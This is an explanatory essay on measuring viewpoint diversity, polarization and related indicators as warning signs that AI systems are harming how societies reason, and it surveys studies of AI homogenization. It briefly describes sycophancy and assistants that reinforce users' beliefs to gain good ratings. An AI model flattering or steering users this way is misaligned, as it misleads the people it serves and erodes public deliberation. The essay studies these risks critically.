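# Measures of public reasoning as warning signs of harmful AI influence on society

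## Why judge an AI's influence by how well a society reasons?

Measures of public reasoning describe how the members of a society form beliefs, argue about them and revise them. Political scientists, psychologists and survey researchers built many of these measures long before chatbots existed, to study elections, the press and parliaments. A more recent proposal in AI governance would use them as warning signs that AI systems are harming society. Five measures are the main candidates. Viewpoint diversity is the number of distinct positions a population holds and how evenly people are spread across them. Polarization is the division of a population into internally similar groups that stand far apart in opinion or dislike each other. Trust calibration is how closely people's reliance on a source matches its reliability. The other two are the quality of public argument and a society's ability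 to change course, meaning its capacity to notice an error, decide against it and reverse it without unbearable harm or expense.

The proposal responds to a difficulty in checking an AI's work. People usually judge a tool by its results, such as whether a program passes its tests. But if a government consults an AI for thirty years on schooling, media law and constitutional reform, and asks it to help the country towards a good future, nobody can compare the AI's work with that future, because nobody has written down what it contains. Waiting for the result doesn't help much, since some of the decisions will be permanent by then. Asking people whether they like the result also fails, because the AI has spent thirty years shaping what they believe and want. Their approval might reflect good advice, or only effective steering. Steering here means any influence by an AI system that shifts what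 a population believes, values or decides, whether or not anyone intended it.

Process oversight checks whether people still hear rival views, tell reliable sources from unreliable ones and undo their mistakes. The overseer can check this without knowing the right answers to the questions people are debating. A society that can do these things has some chance of catching harmful AI influence by itself. If it loses these abilities, it may go badly wrong while its citizens still tell pollsters that things are fine.

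### Aiming at a way station

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, states the underlying goal most clearly in *Viatopia* (2026). He defines a viatopia as a halfway stage at which a society is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody can yet describe that future. He compares such a society to a teenager who has no idea what to do in life but can see that a good education will keep options open. MacAskill contrasts this approach with utopianism, which aims at an ideal end state and has a bad record because each generation's ideal looks abhorrent to its descendants. He also contrasts it with "protopianism", which means fixing the most urgent problem and then the next one. He thinks protopianism gives little guidance when many huge problems arrive together and somebody has to rank them.

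Viatopia generalises an older idea, the long reflection, which MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord both promoted. In Ord's version, humanity first reduces the risk of its own destruction to a very low level, then takes its time working out what is worth wanting, and only afterwards acts on the answer. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* collects estimates of how long this would take, ranging from thousands of years to a million or more.

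Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubted that anyone could reach such a period with the big questions still open. Ending the danger of nuclear war might take a world government or a single dominant power, and whether to create either is the kind of question the reflection was supposed to settle. So is whether to enhance human intelligence so that people can reflect better. This is a strong objection to a long reflection that begins after the danger has passed. It also strengthens the case for monitoring public reasoning now, since societies will make many of their largest choices before then, with whatever ability to reason they have at the time.

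MacAskill lists five conditions that would let a society steer itself, and calls the list provisional. His essay contains no indicators, so the pairing of conditions with indicators below is an interpretation, and it is looser in some rows than in others.

| Condition for self-steering | Candidate measures | How well they fit |
|---|---|---|
| Many different futures stay possible | Ability to change course | Close |
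| People can reflect on their values and want to | Trust calibration | Partial: it shows whether people over-rely on AI, but not whether they reflect |
| Better arguments win out over time in collective deliberation | Quality of public argument, viewpoint diversity, polarization | Close for argument quality, indirect for the other two |
| Decisions help people realise what they value | Ability to change course, trust in institutions | Weak: a responsive government can still serve manipulated wishes |
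| Nobody can easily overturn these arrangements | Polarization, at most | Very weak |

The top and bottom rows also conflict, because a society that can reverse anything can reverse its own safeguards. MacAskill's answer, given in a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, is to fix a process of deliberation and leave the outcome open, much as the American Constitutional Convention did. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) offers a practical version, in which major new laws and institutions would lapse after, say, twenty years unless legislators renewed them. The founders of Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, similarly began with interim agreements and opened talks on permanent ones five years later. So an overseer who watches a society's ability to change course has to distinguish ordinary decisions, where easy reversal is a good sign, from the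 rules for making them, where it may be a bad one.

### How AI reaches public reasoning

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways AI could damage a society's ability to form accurate beliefs and reason well.

Persuasion is the most familiar form of harmful AI influence. It includes deliberate uses, such as political manipulation and radicalization, and unintended harm, such as that from sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user.

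Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to a tool. Most of the evidence on cognitive offloading to AI had come from surveys and interviews until *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found both effects in a series of randomized trials. People can offload beliefs as well as tasks. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes cases in which a person endorses a claim mainly because an AI system endorsed it, or goes on believing it because the system keeps affirming it. Some of these cases are trivial, such as taking a chatbot's word on which shop to visit. The effect can also spread from one belief to related ones.

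The third route is a feedback loop in which people absorb what AI systems write, and AI systems absorb what people and other AI systems write. Yang and colleagues argue that such loops already cause homogenization, a loss of viewpoint diversity as people's ideas or wording converge, and may later cause fragmentation.

These routes would leave different traces, which is one reason to watch several measures at once. Surveys can detect the changes in opinion that successful persuasion causes, but offloading might not change opinions at all. A population could hold the same views as ten years earlier but have lost the ability to defend or revise them, and opinion polls would not detect the loss. Yang and colleagues expect the routes to amplify one another. They also think AI could improve public reasoning to an unprecedented degree, though not by default, so an overseer should be prepared for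 the measures to improve as well.

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, addresses the political side. It starts from what they call collective self-determination, a society's capacity to form shared judgments about common problems and act on them through accountable institutions. It lists seven ways AI could weaken that capacity, including two that concern beliefs and have nearly opposite effects.

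Belief homogenization begins in training, when developers tune their models towards answers that human raters find helpful and safe. This narrows the range of ideas the models express. When officials, journalists and citizens then use a few similarly tuned models to draft and summarise, public debate draws on fewer ways of framing issues. The draft argues that agreement that used to rest on shared evidence may come to rest on the models' shared defaults, though it does not predict mass conversion to one ideology. Companies do have a commercial reason to build models that produce novel ideas for scientific research. According to the draft, that incentive is likely to be weak in government communications, legal compliance and everyday conversation, where people prefer safe and consistent wording.

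An assistant that remembers its user, adapts to that user's doubts and earns good ratings for agreeing can reinforce existing beliefs, one user at a time. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concede that earlier fears about online "filter bubbles" were overstated. Their own warning applies if memory and personalization become widespread, if assistants displace or supplement sources that used to expose people to disagreement, and if providers gain more from keeping users than from correcting them. An assistant could also do the opposite by putting an opponent's argument into terms its user finds compelling.

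Both processes can happen at once, making people sound more alike while their beliefs drift apart. An index that averaged measures of wording and belief might then show no change, because the convergence in wording could offset the division in belief.

Tests on the AI model itself would miss most of this damage, so we need to look for it in the population. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues stress that systems which are helpful, harmless and within policy in every conversation can still do this damage in aggregate. The conversations are also private. A newspaper's rivals can publicly attack a slanted article, but they have nothing to attack when the slant is spread across a million separate chats.

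### From an indicator to an oversight signal

An indicator is a repeatable measurement that serves as evidence about something nobody can observe directly. It becomes an oversight signal when it has a baseline, an alarm level and a named body that must respond when a reading crosses that level. Most of the measures researchers have proposed so far are only indicators.

Suppose a yearly survey finds that the number of distinct positions on immigration has fallen from eight to five. Without a baseline, nobody knows whether five is low or whether the number always falls before an election. Without an alarm level chosen in advance, anyone can argue afterwards that the drop was too small to matter. If no institution has a duty to respond, the result gets reported and studied, but nobody has to act on it. The signal's usefulness also depends on lead time and attribution. Lead time is the interval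 between the alarm and the point at which the harm can no longer be undone. An alarm after that point can only document the harm. Attribution means linking the change to a particular cause. It matters because a recession or a popular politician can also narrow the range of opinion, and restricting an AI system won't reverse a change caused by a recession.

By Wiblin's account, hundreds of millions of people turn to AI on personal matters that include political opinions, so measurements that begin in 2026 will have a partly AI-shaped society as their baseline. Older surveys help where they exist, but nobody was asking about reliance on chatbots in 2015. A forum essay, *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, raises the worse possibility that a society whose reasoning had already declined before measurement began may be unable to recognise further trouble or organise a response. (Gradual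 disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence as AI takes over more of the work of running a society.) Comparison with an earlier year can reveal only what has changed since then, not whether the society was reasoning well at the time.

Some research has addressed alarm levels. *Epistemic Destabilization* is about knowledge claims being produced faster than people and institutions can check them. It proposes four measurable signals for diagnosing collapse, including fatigue among the checkers. A threshold for that fatigue is more useful than a general warning about information overload, provided that somebody can measure fatigue and that the number reflects it accurately.

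That proviso is construct validity, which means that a measure captures what it is named after. Viewpoint diversity falls when people stop thinking for themselves, but it also falls when good evidence settles a question, as happened with smoking and lung cancer. Counting positions doesn't distinguish the two cases. AI can also break a measure that used to work. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give the example of public comments on proposed regulations. Officials have long treated the coherence, polish and volume of comments as rough signs of how much citizens know and care. Once most people draft their comments with AI, the polish remains but no longer reflects effort, even though every comment comes from a real citizen and breaks no rule. An index of argument quality based on the same features would rise, and an overseer would mistake the rise for an improvement in public reasoning.

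False alarms are the other persistent difficulty. Suppose an agency reads five indicators four times a year, and ordinary fluctuation trips the alarm on one reading in twenty. That makes about one false alarm a year. If real harm begins once in twenty years and the system never misses it, the agency will answer about 21 alarms to find one real case. These numbers are invented, but slow social statistics are noisy and serious harm is presumably rare. The agency can reduce false alarms by raising the alarm threshold, but then it will detect real harm later. The right threshold depends on how disruptive the response is. The agency can tolerate fairly frequent false alarms if each one only triggers a closer look, but not if each one switches off a widely used AI system.

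### Whose idea of good reasoning?

All this assumes that overseers can say what reasoning well means without relying on a view about where society should end up, which a sceptic will deny. Each of the five measures treats one direction as better than the other, and the preferred direction looks much like a liberal democracy with an active press. A religious community that regards its central questions as settled would score badly on viewpoint diversity and willingness to revise, but its members would not think they were reasoning badly. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also draw their standard from Hélène Landemore and Jürgen Habermas, two theorists of deliberative democracy. The sceptic would conclude that an overseer who acts on an alarm pushes society towards one picture of the good life while claiming only to protect public debate about it.

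Stocker also argues, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, that some worthwhile values are incompatible, such as the freedoms of Athens and the discipline of Sparta. If so, better argument may not bring people closer together, and to count continued disagreement as failure in a measure of public reasoning is to assume that a single answer exists.

The usual reply appeals to a thin standard, one that people with quite different goals could share. The Forethought essay on viatopia borrows from John Rawls, who called things such as health and freedom of thought primary goods because rational people want them whatever else they want. By analogy, people could share an interest in a few features of public reasoning, because someone who relies on false information will pursue any goal badly.

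The reply works best for trust calibration on factual matters, since a priest and a trade unionist both lose when they rely on a source that gets the facts wrong. On moral questions, people don't agree on what a reliable source would be, so the standard is no longer thin. The reply works fairly well for the ability to change course while people don't know who will win, because each group has reason to want a way back in case it loses. The winner's reason fades once the result is known, so it is better to agree on this measure early. The reply works worst for viewpoint diversity and polarization. The campaign against slavery polarized the United States, and few people now wish it had been more restrained. For these two measures, crossing an alarm level can justify an inquiry but isn't enough to conclude that an AI's influence is harmful.

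People who judge a society by its process rather than its outcomes can still disagree about which process to trust. In the comments on the forum copy of the essay *What sort of post superintelligence society should we aim for?*, one person proposed competitive markets, with taxes on harmful side effects. Another replied that, under the relevant economic theorem, such markets are guaranteed only to reach a state in which nobody can gain without someone else losing, and that billions of people could stay poor in such a state. The first then agreed that redistribution mattered. Both were judging a process by where it might lead. People who defend open debate probably do the same, and a standard of good reasoning will partly reflect the outcomes hoped for by the people who write it.

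The sceptic's objection is a good reason for overseers to keep their standard short and open to revision, but not to abandon it. Declining to monitor AI's influence isn't neutral, because the dispositions of widely used AI systems steer people anyway. Wiblin and MacAskill agree that a handful of people inside a few companies set those dispositions. A published standard is better than an unpublished one because citizens can challenge it.

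It is unclear whether anyone can define good deliberation (weighing reasons with others before deciding) well enough to protect it. One proposal is to separate deliberation from competition. AI systems would compete for money and power on people's behalf, while people took their time deciding what they want. Persuasion undermines this separation, because listening to others is how people correct their mistakes and also how rivals manipulate them, often in the same conversation. To shield deliberation from competitive pressure, an overseer would need a definition of manipulation, and no definition is generally accepted.

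Competition may also have helped spread some of the habits now regarded as good reasoning, because communities with badly mistaken beliefs have tended to lose wealth and influence to others. If AI systems did the competing and everyone lived comfortably whatever they believed, this pressure would weaken, and standards of argument could drift as fashions in clothing do. There is little evidence that whole societies permanently decline in this way, but such drift would be hard to detect because the standards of the people setting the alarm levels would be drifting too.

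A partial solution is to sort the failures by how much theory it takes to recognise them. Thoughtful people today can identify some, such as a public that believes fabricated evidence, a legislature that can't repeal a law nearly everyone regrets, or citizens who repeat a chatbot's conclusion but can give no reason for it. Researchers can build indicators for these without a complete theory of deliberation. Other failures would be visible only to people who reason better than anyone does now, so baselines drawn from present-day societies won't reveal them.

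## How is diversity of views measured, and does AI use reduce it?

Suppose a survey sorts a country's opinions on schooling into five positions. Simply counting the positions is a crude way to measure diversity, because a position with one supporter counts for as much as a position with a million. Researchers often use Shannon entropy instead, which also reflects each position's share of the public. If the shares are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the entropy is

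H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Entropy is zero when everyone agrees and highest when all the positions are equally popular.

Entropy has an awkward scale. A public with ten equally popular positions is twice as diverse as a public with five, but its entropy is only 0.69 higher. Raising e to the power of the entropy, H, solves this and gives the effective number of views. A public with an effective number of 3 is as diverse as one split evenly among three positions. Ecologists measure species diversity the same way and call the result Hill-Shannon diversity.

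If 20% of the public holds each of the five positions, H is 1.61 and the effective number is 5. If one position grows to 60% and the other four shrink to 10% each, H falls to 0.31 + 0.92 = 1.23, and the effective number falls to about 3.4. All five positions still have supporters, but diversity, as measured by the effective number, has fallen by about a third.

Essays and conversations don't come sorted into positions, so researchers who work with text usually measure mean pairwise distance, the average difference across all pairs of texts. To compare texts, they use an embedding, a program that turns each text into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. In the survey case, if two people count as 0 apart when they agree and 1 apart when they don't, the mean pairwise distance is the chance that two people picked at random disagree. This is 80% for the even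 split above and 60% for the lopsided one.

The effective number doesn't measure how far apart the positions are. A country split evenly between two camps scores 2 whether the camps disagree over a detail of school funding or want to imprison each other. Polarization measures are used to distinguish these cases.

### Grouping changes the answer

The result also depends heavily on how the analyst decides which opinions count as the same view. Here are the lopsided public's views again, grouped in three ways.

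| Grouping | Shares (%) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Five positions | 60, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 3.4 |
| The four small positions merged into "other" | 60, 40 | 2.0 |
| The large position split into three versions | 20, 20, 20, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 6.6 |

Nobody in this public has changed their mind between the rows. An overseer therefore has to settle on the grouping before taking a baseline, and decide in advance how to handle a new position that fits none of the old categories.

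Measured diversity can depend on whether answers that list several options are included. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 language models and had another model label what each one compared time to. The effective number of comparisons was 6.23. But 132 of the answers offered several metaphors, and among the answers that gave only one, the number was 1.86. Both figures are correct, but the higher one describes the range available to a reader who considers every suggestion, while the lower one describes what readers get when an answer gives them a single metaphor.

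Analysts also have to choose what to count. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) distinguishes essays that converge in their claims from essays that converge in their themes, examples or phrasing, and one kind of convergence can change without the other. When Schaeffer's team told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one embedding-based measure of variety more than tripled. The effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be chance, so an overseer using only the embedding measure would have reported a large recovery in diversity that the count of ideas doesn't support.

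Opinion surveys can miss convergence in how words are interpreted. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT to screen its library for books depicting "sex acts", as a new state law required. If every district did the same, a single interpretation of that phrase could take hold everywhere, even while residents still disagreed about the law.

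### What language models write

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025, since revised) contains the largest count of claims in AI output. The researchers put 200 prompts on each of 155 topics to 27 models, the newest of them GPT-5, and collected 1.7 million answers. Software split the answers into 70 million claims and grouped the claims that implied one another. The researchers then calculated the effective number of distinct claims on each topic. Comparing samples of equal size would have made repetitive models look more diverse relative to the others, because a few thousand claims can include nearly everything a repetitive model says but only a small part of what a more varied one says. The researchers therefore trimmed the samples to cover, as far as possible, the same estimated share of each source's claims.

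Diversity rose over three years in every model family except one, a more encouraging result than most earlier research would suggest. GPT-5 had the most diverse output of the models, with an effective number of 2,621 claims per topic, compared with 3,110 for up to 40 pages from a Google search. Models that could consult web pages before answering were considerably more diverse than the same models without them, and large models were less diverse than small ones. The claims also showed an imbalance that a single diversity score would hide. On topics specific to one country, they matched English Wikipedia more than the local-language version for five of the eight countries tested, and they did not match the local-language version significantly more for any country.

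The diversity score doesn't measure whether claims are true. An invented date counts as a new claim, so errors raise the score, and small models may look diverse partly because they make more errors. Wright and colleagues instead suggest that large models memorize more. The comparison with search also overstates the diversity people usually get from search, because few people read 40 pages on a topic. If everyone stopped at the top result, the public might encounter fewer claims than if everyone questioned a chatbot in their own words.

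Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, drew a more pessimistic conclusion from pairwise similarity. They took 100 open-ended requests based on real user queries and collected 50 answers to each request from each of more than 70 models. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

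These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how answers with different ideas score on the same scale. Jiang and colleagues compared their results with pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2, but they acknowledge in the current version of their paper that this isn't a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues built a stricter baseline from pairs of answers to the same request that used different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is still some convergence, but much less than the original comparison implied.

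Neither team had a human baseline. About 80% of the answers in Schaeffer's sample compared time to a river, but that comparison dates back to Heraclitus, and a human sample might be just as repetitive. Schaeffer's team abandoned a small pilot with crowdworkers because they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions. Anyone trying to measure unaided human diversity now will face the same difficulty.

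*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compares models' and people's ideas for products that students could buy for under $50. Potential buyers preferred the AI's ideas on average, and an AI idea was seven times as likely as a human one to rank in the top tenth. But the AI's ideas were more similar to one another. The paper's reanalysis of data from three other creativity studies found the same pattern, with gaps that ranged from small to very large. Newer models came closer to human diversity without reaching it. Generating 1,000 ideas instead of 100 almost closed the gap in coverage, so models can produce the unusual ideas but rarely do.

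These scores don't identify which views disappear. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) looked for missing views in AI answers about climate change. They compared raw models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions that had gone through post-training, in which developers tune a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably. They collected 92,800 short answers from 29 model variants and sorted the solutions mentioned into 48 topics. Post-training made renewable energy more prominent and made alternative economic systems, social and political approaches, and nuclear power less prominent. In answers about homelessness and poverty, universal basic income became more prominent and reform of landlord practices less so. Nuclear power became prominent again in a group of newer commercial models, so the solutions that lose prominence can vary between models.

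Peter and colleagues write that renewable energy became almost 50 times more likely to appear, but their figure is an odds ratio, which makes the change sound larger than it is to most readers. If a raw model mentioned renewables in 30% of its answers, odds 45 times as high would raise that to about 95%, or roughly three times as often. Their prompts may also have contributed to the result. One asked for the "best concrete pathway" out of the climate crisis, and a model trained to follow instructions might well answer with wind farms and leave out a transformation of society. Still, topic counts have a practical advantage over a general diversity score, because an overseer can show citizens which topics are becoming less common and ask whether they mind.

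### What people write with AI

People edit and reject what a chatbot suggests, so models that express a narrow range of views don't necessarily make the public's views less diverse. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) points out that most earlier studies compared pure AI text with pure human text, which leaves out people who write with AI's help.

The best-known exception is a 2024 story-writing experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser. According to the summary in *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), access to AI ideas made individual stories more novel and useful, especially those by the least creative writers, but also made the stories more similar to one another. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, pooled experiments of this kind and found that working with AI lowered the diversity of ideas by 0.86 standard deviations, a large effect. The estimate is based on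 only six comparisons from four studies, with 1,017 participants in total. Its plausible range is 0.40 to 1.33.

*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) examines how the loss of diversity depends on how people use AI. Participants wrote very short stories or proposed hypotheses, such as why the stars might be vanishing one by one. Some worked alone, some finished a draft by the AI, and some wrote a draft for the AI to finish. The study also included answers generated entirely by the model, to represent users who copy its output unchanged. These copied answers had the highest quality but showed the largest loss of diversity. Answers written jointly with the AI, in either order, were more diverse than copied ones but less diverse than those people wrote alone. If some participants assigned to work alone secretly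 used a chatbot, the real gap in diversity between working alone and using AI is probably larger.

Nguyen and colleagues also give a formula for diversity when only a fraction x of the population uses the AI:

D(x) = (1 − x)² D(unaided) + x² D(aided) + 2x(1 − x) D(between).

Diversity here is the average distance between two people picked at random. Both may be unaided, both may use AI, or there may be one of each, and each kind of pair has its own average distance. Suppose, for illustration, that the distance is 0.60 among unaided people, 0.40 among AI users, and 0.60 between the two groups. Diversity is then 0.60 before anyone adopts the AI, 0.55 when half the population has, and 0.40 when everyone has, so three quarters of the loss occurs in the second half of adoption. If the distance between the groups is 0.70 instead, diversity at half adoption is still 0.60, because AI users who write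 alike but differ from everyone else add a new cluster. An overseer who watched only the total could see no net drop until most people had adopted the tool. Measuring users and non-users separately would reveal the convergence much sooner.

The formula treats the two groups as independent. In a real society non-users read what users write, so their own diversity might fall too.

AI use does not always reduce diversity. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports a replication of Doshi and Hauser's experiment, modified so that the AI's suggestions came from a range of invented characters. The stories did not become significantly more alike. The sample was 97, compared with 293 in the original, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. However, the result fits Nguyen's finding that using a mixture of AI sources helps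 preserve diversity.

When people use AI probably matters too. According to *One Tool, One Taste?*, AI reduces diversity when it helps people find ideas, but largely doesn't when it polishes ideas they already have. Nguyen and colleagues did find a loss of diversity when AI finished people's own drafts. The two results may be compatible, because Nguyen's team compared embeddings of whole texts, which would reflect convergence in style even if the underlying ideas remained as varied.

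Most of this research concerns stories, hypotheses and product ideas. People may hold on to a political conviction much more firmly than to a plot they borrowed for a paid writing task, in which they have no stake. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) does offer some evidence about opinions, citing earlier work in which AI writing tools steered users towards the viewpoints favoured in the model's output. But these experiments don't follow the opinions of a whole population as it takes up AI. The case that people who share an AI write more alike is fairly strong, but it is much less certain that they come to believe the same things.

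### Early and late convergence

A fall in diversity can also mean that people have learned something, as when they came to agree that smoking causes lung cancer. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) used a simulation to work out when convergence does damage.

In their model, 100 research teams look for the best combination of 20 yes-or-no choices, such as which animal to test a drug on or which software to use for predictions. In the main runs, the benefit of each choice depends on nine of the others, so a team can reach a point where no single change helps even though a much better combination exists. In each round, a team either copies a more successful neighbour, tries changing one choice within its own expertise, or consults an AI. The AI can advise on ten of the 20 choices, and it recommends the best-performing team's current choices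 on those ten, regardless of the asking team's other choices. The researchers measured diversity as the average number of choices on which two teams differed, added up over the whole run.

The AI reduced this running total by 25% on average, by shortening the time teams spent trying different things before they agreed. A measurement taken only at the end of the run would not have shown the difference, because nearly every community finished in agreement, with or without AI.

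The size of the drop in diversity was a poor guide to the harm. When the AI's half of the problem was nearly independent of the other half, diversity fell a great deal, but teams did better than they would have without the AI, at least if they didn't consult it too often. When the two halves depended on each other, diversity fell less, but results stagnated or got worse. Some communities settled too soon on a combination that was merely good. In others, teams wasted rounds on advice that didn't suit the rest of their plan instead of exploring.

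Early success was also a poor guide to the final result. In the first tenth of the run, communities with AI were ahead whether their teams had narrow or broad expertise. Communities whose teams could explore only five of the 20 choices by themselves kept a small advantage to the end. Those whose teams could explore 15 often finished behind similar communities without AI, because their teams lost more by ending their own search early.

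Fazelpour and colleagues tried two remedies. Drawing the advice at random from the top tenth of teams helped only when the two halves of the problem were nearly separate. Advice that took account of each team's existing choices helped in a much wider range of cases, and light use of it preserved diversity or even raised it slightly. But that version of the AI can always identify the change that would most improve a team's results, which real assistants can't. It also has little in common with a personalized chatbot that pleases users by agreeing with them.

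The simulated teams can see how well they are doing, but voters choosing a school system mostly can't. The order of events can still help an overseer interpret a fall in diversity. Suppose that schools use five methods of teaching reading, and nearly all switch to one of them within two years. If trials comparing the methods came first, the schools were probably learning. If there were no trials, and teachers had begun planning lessons with the same AI assistant, the schools may have given up four methods without finding out whether any of them was better. To tell these cases apart, the overseer needs frequent measurements of diversity and a dated record of the evidence. The order of events is much less helpful on questions of value, such as what schools are for, because there are no trials to record.

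## How is polarization measured, and what would a rise or fall say about AI?

Measures of polarization capture how far apart people are, which a count of views leaves out. Some measure ideological polarization, which is the distance between opinions. Others measure affective polarization, which is dislike between rival groups, usually supporters of different parties. The two are measured separately because either can occur with little or none of the other, and AI could change one alone. A chatbot that gives each side better arguments for what it already thinks might drive opinions apart without changing how the sides feel about each other. A news feed full of the other party's rudest members might increase dislike without changing opinions.

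The simplest measure of ideological polarization is variance. An analyst places everyone's opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, finds the average, and takes the mean of the squared distances from it. Variance reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half the population is at each end.

Variance doesn't register clustering well. Suppose a public spread evenly over five positions, at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, gathers into two equal camps at 0.25 and 0.75. Variance halves, from 0.125 to 0.0625, because the extremes have emptied. But the country now consists of two solid blocs with nobody in between, and many people would call that more polarized. The economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray published an index in 1994 that can capture the change:

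P = K × Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ^(1+α) × pⱼ × |yᵢ − yⱼ|

Here pᵢ is the share of people who hold position i, and yᵢ is where that position falls on the scale. |yᵢ − yⱼ| is the distance between two positions, which Esteban and Ray treat as the source of alienation between the people who hold them. The two sums run over every pair of positions. If α were zero, the formula would give the mean pairwise distance. A positive α adds what Esteban and Ray call identification: people feel a division more strongly when many others hold the same position as they do, so large groups count for more than their share. Their assumptions about how a polarization index should behave limit α to values between zero and about 1.6. K is a constant that sets the units.

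When α and K are both 1, the index rises from 0.08 to 0.125 as the five positions collapse into two camps. When α is below about 0.5, the same change lowers the index, as it does the variance. Two analysts with the same survey data could therefore report opposite trends if they used different values of α, so an overseer needs to choose α before seeing the data.

### Three populations

The table applies several measures to three publics that choose among the same five positions.

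| Measure | Half at each extreme | Spread evenly | All at one extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Esteban–Ray index (α = 1, K = 1) | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Share of positions nobody holds | 60% | 0% | 80% |
| Effective number of views | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Average position | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

If an AI persuaded people whose views were evenly spread to adopt a single extreme position, both polarization indices would drop to zero, even though the AI had steered them about as much as it could. An overseer who treated low polarization as healthy would wrongly count this as a success. The effective number of views would at least show the loss of diversity.

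Even that measure fails if the public agreed to begin with. Suppose everyone starts at 0 and an AI moves them all to 1. If x is the share who have moved so far, variance and the Esteban–Ray index in the table both equal x(1 − x), which climbs to 0.25 at the halfway point and then returns to zero. Surveys taken before and after would show the same polarization and the same effective number of views, although every citizen had changed their mind. An agency that began measuring at the halfway point would see only a steady fall in polarization. The average position does reveal the shift, and any survey that measures polarization on a scale already contains it, so an overseer should always publish the average alongside polarization.

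The row for positions nobody holds ranks the three publics differently, and it also measures something researchers call polarization. Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Polarization*, distinguish nine meanings of the word. In one, which they call coverage, a society is polarized when its members' opinions occupy only a narrow part of the possible range, so the unanimous public is the most polarized of the three. They also report that the political scientists Morris Fiorina and Samuel Abrams look for moderates moving to both sides in balance, and don't count a build-up of opinion on one side as polarization. On that view, a public that moved together to one extreme would not have polarized.

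Bramson and colleagues note that for any two of the nine meanings of polarization, one measure could rise in a possible public while the other stays still or falls. In the American Congress, for example, the account they follow holds that the parties' positions did not shift much over several decades, but members came to vote with their own party much more reliably. Polarization rose in the sense of agreement within groups, while the distance between groups changed little.

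AI could plausibly cause the same pattern among voters. If supporters of each party drafted their arguments with similar assistants, each party's views might become more uniform while its average position stayed the same. This would be homogenization within each party and polarization between them. The parties might also come to oppose each other on many issues, including some on which their members used to find allies in the other party. Charts that each track a single issue can't show that change. An overseer would need to measure separately the distance between groups, the spread within each group and how closely views on different issues are linked.

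### What thermometer questions capture

Researchers usually measure affective polarization with a feeling thermometer, a survey question on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They subtract a person's rating of the other party from the rating of their own, so someone who gives their own party 80 and the other 30 has a gap of 50. The gap can widen because people warm to their own party or cool towards the other. In the United States, falling ratings of the other party account for most of the growth.

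James Druckman and Matthew Levendusky found in 2019 that Americans asked about "the other party" tend to think of its politicians, whom they like less than its ordinary voters. They also found that thermometer ratings closely matched answers about trust and character traits, but were less closely related to answers about social distance, such as whether people would be comfortable with their child marrying a supporter of the other party. Druckman, Klar and colleagues add in *(Mis)estimating Affective Polarization* (2022) that vague questions exaggerate hostility because they encourage people to rely on inaccurate stereotypes of the other side.

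An AI could change thermometer ratings by changing whom people picture when they rate a party. If assistants answered political questions mostly by quoting party leaders, Democrats might rate "Republicans" lower even if they got on with their Republican neighbours as well as ever. Separate questions about politicians and ordinary voters would detect this. The wording would have to stay the same from the first survey onwards, because switching to a more precise question could by itself lower the measured hostility.

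Even when a wider thermometer gap reflects a real rise in dislike, it is weak evidence of danger to democracy. In experiments, David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Sean Westwood (2023) found no clear evidence that disliking the other party more makes people more willing to abandon democratic norms.

### Feeds and chatbots

The best evidence that an algorithm can change affective polarization comes from a ten-day experiment on X, formerly Twitter, with 1,256 Americans during the 2024 presidential campaign. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reported it in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, which *Science* published in November 2025. Earlier experiments had given mixed results: showing people more content from the other party reduced polarization in one study and increased it in another, and replacing the ranked feed on Facebook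 and Instagram with a chronological one had no detectable effect.

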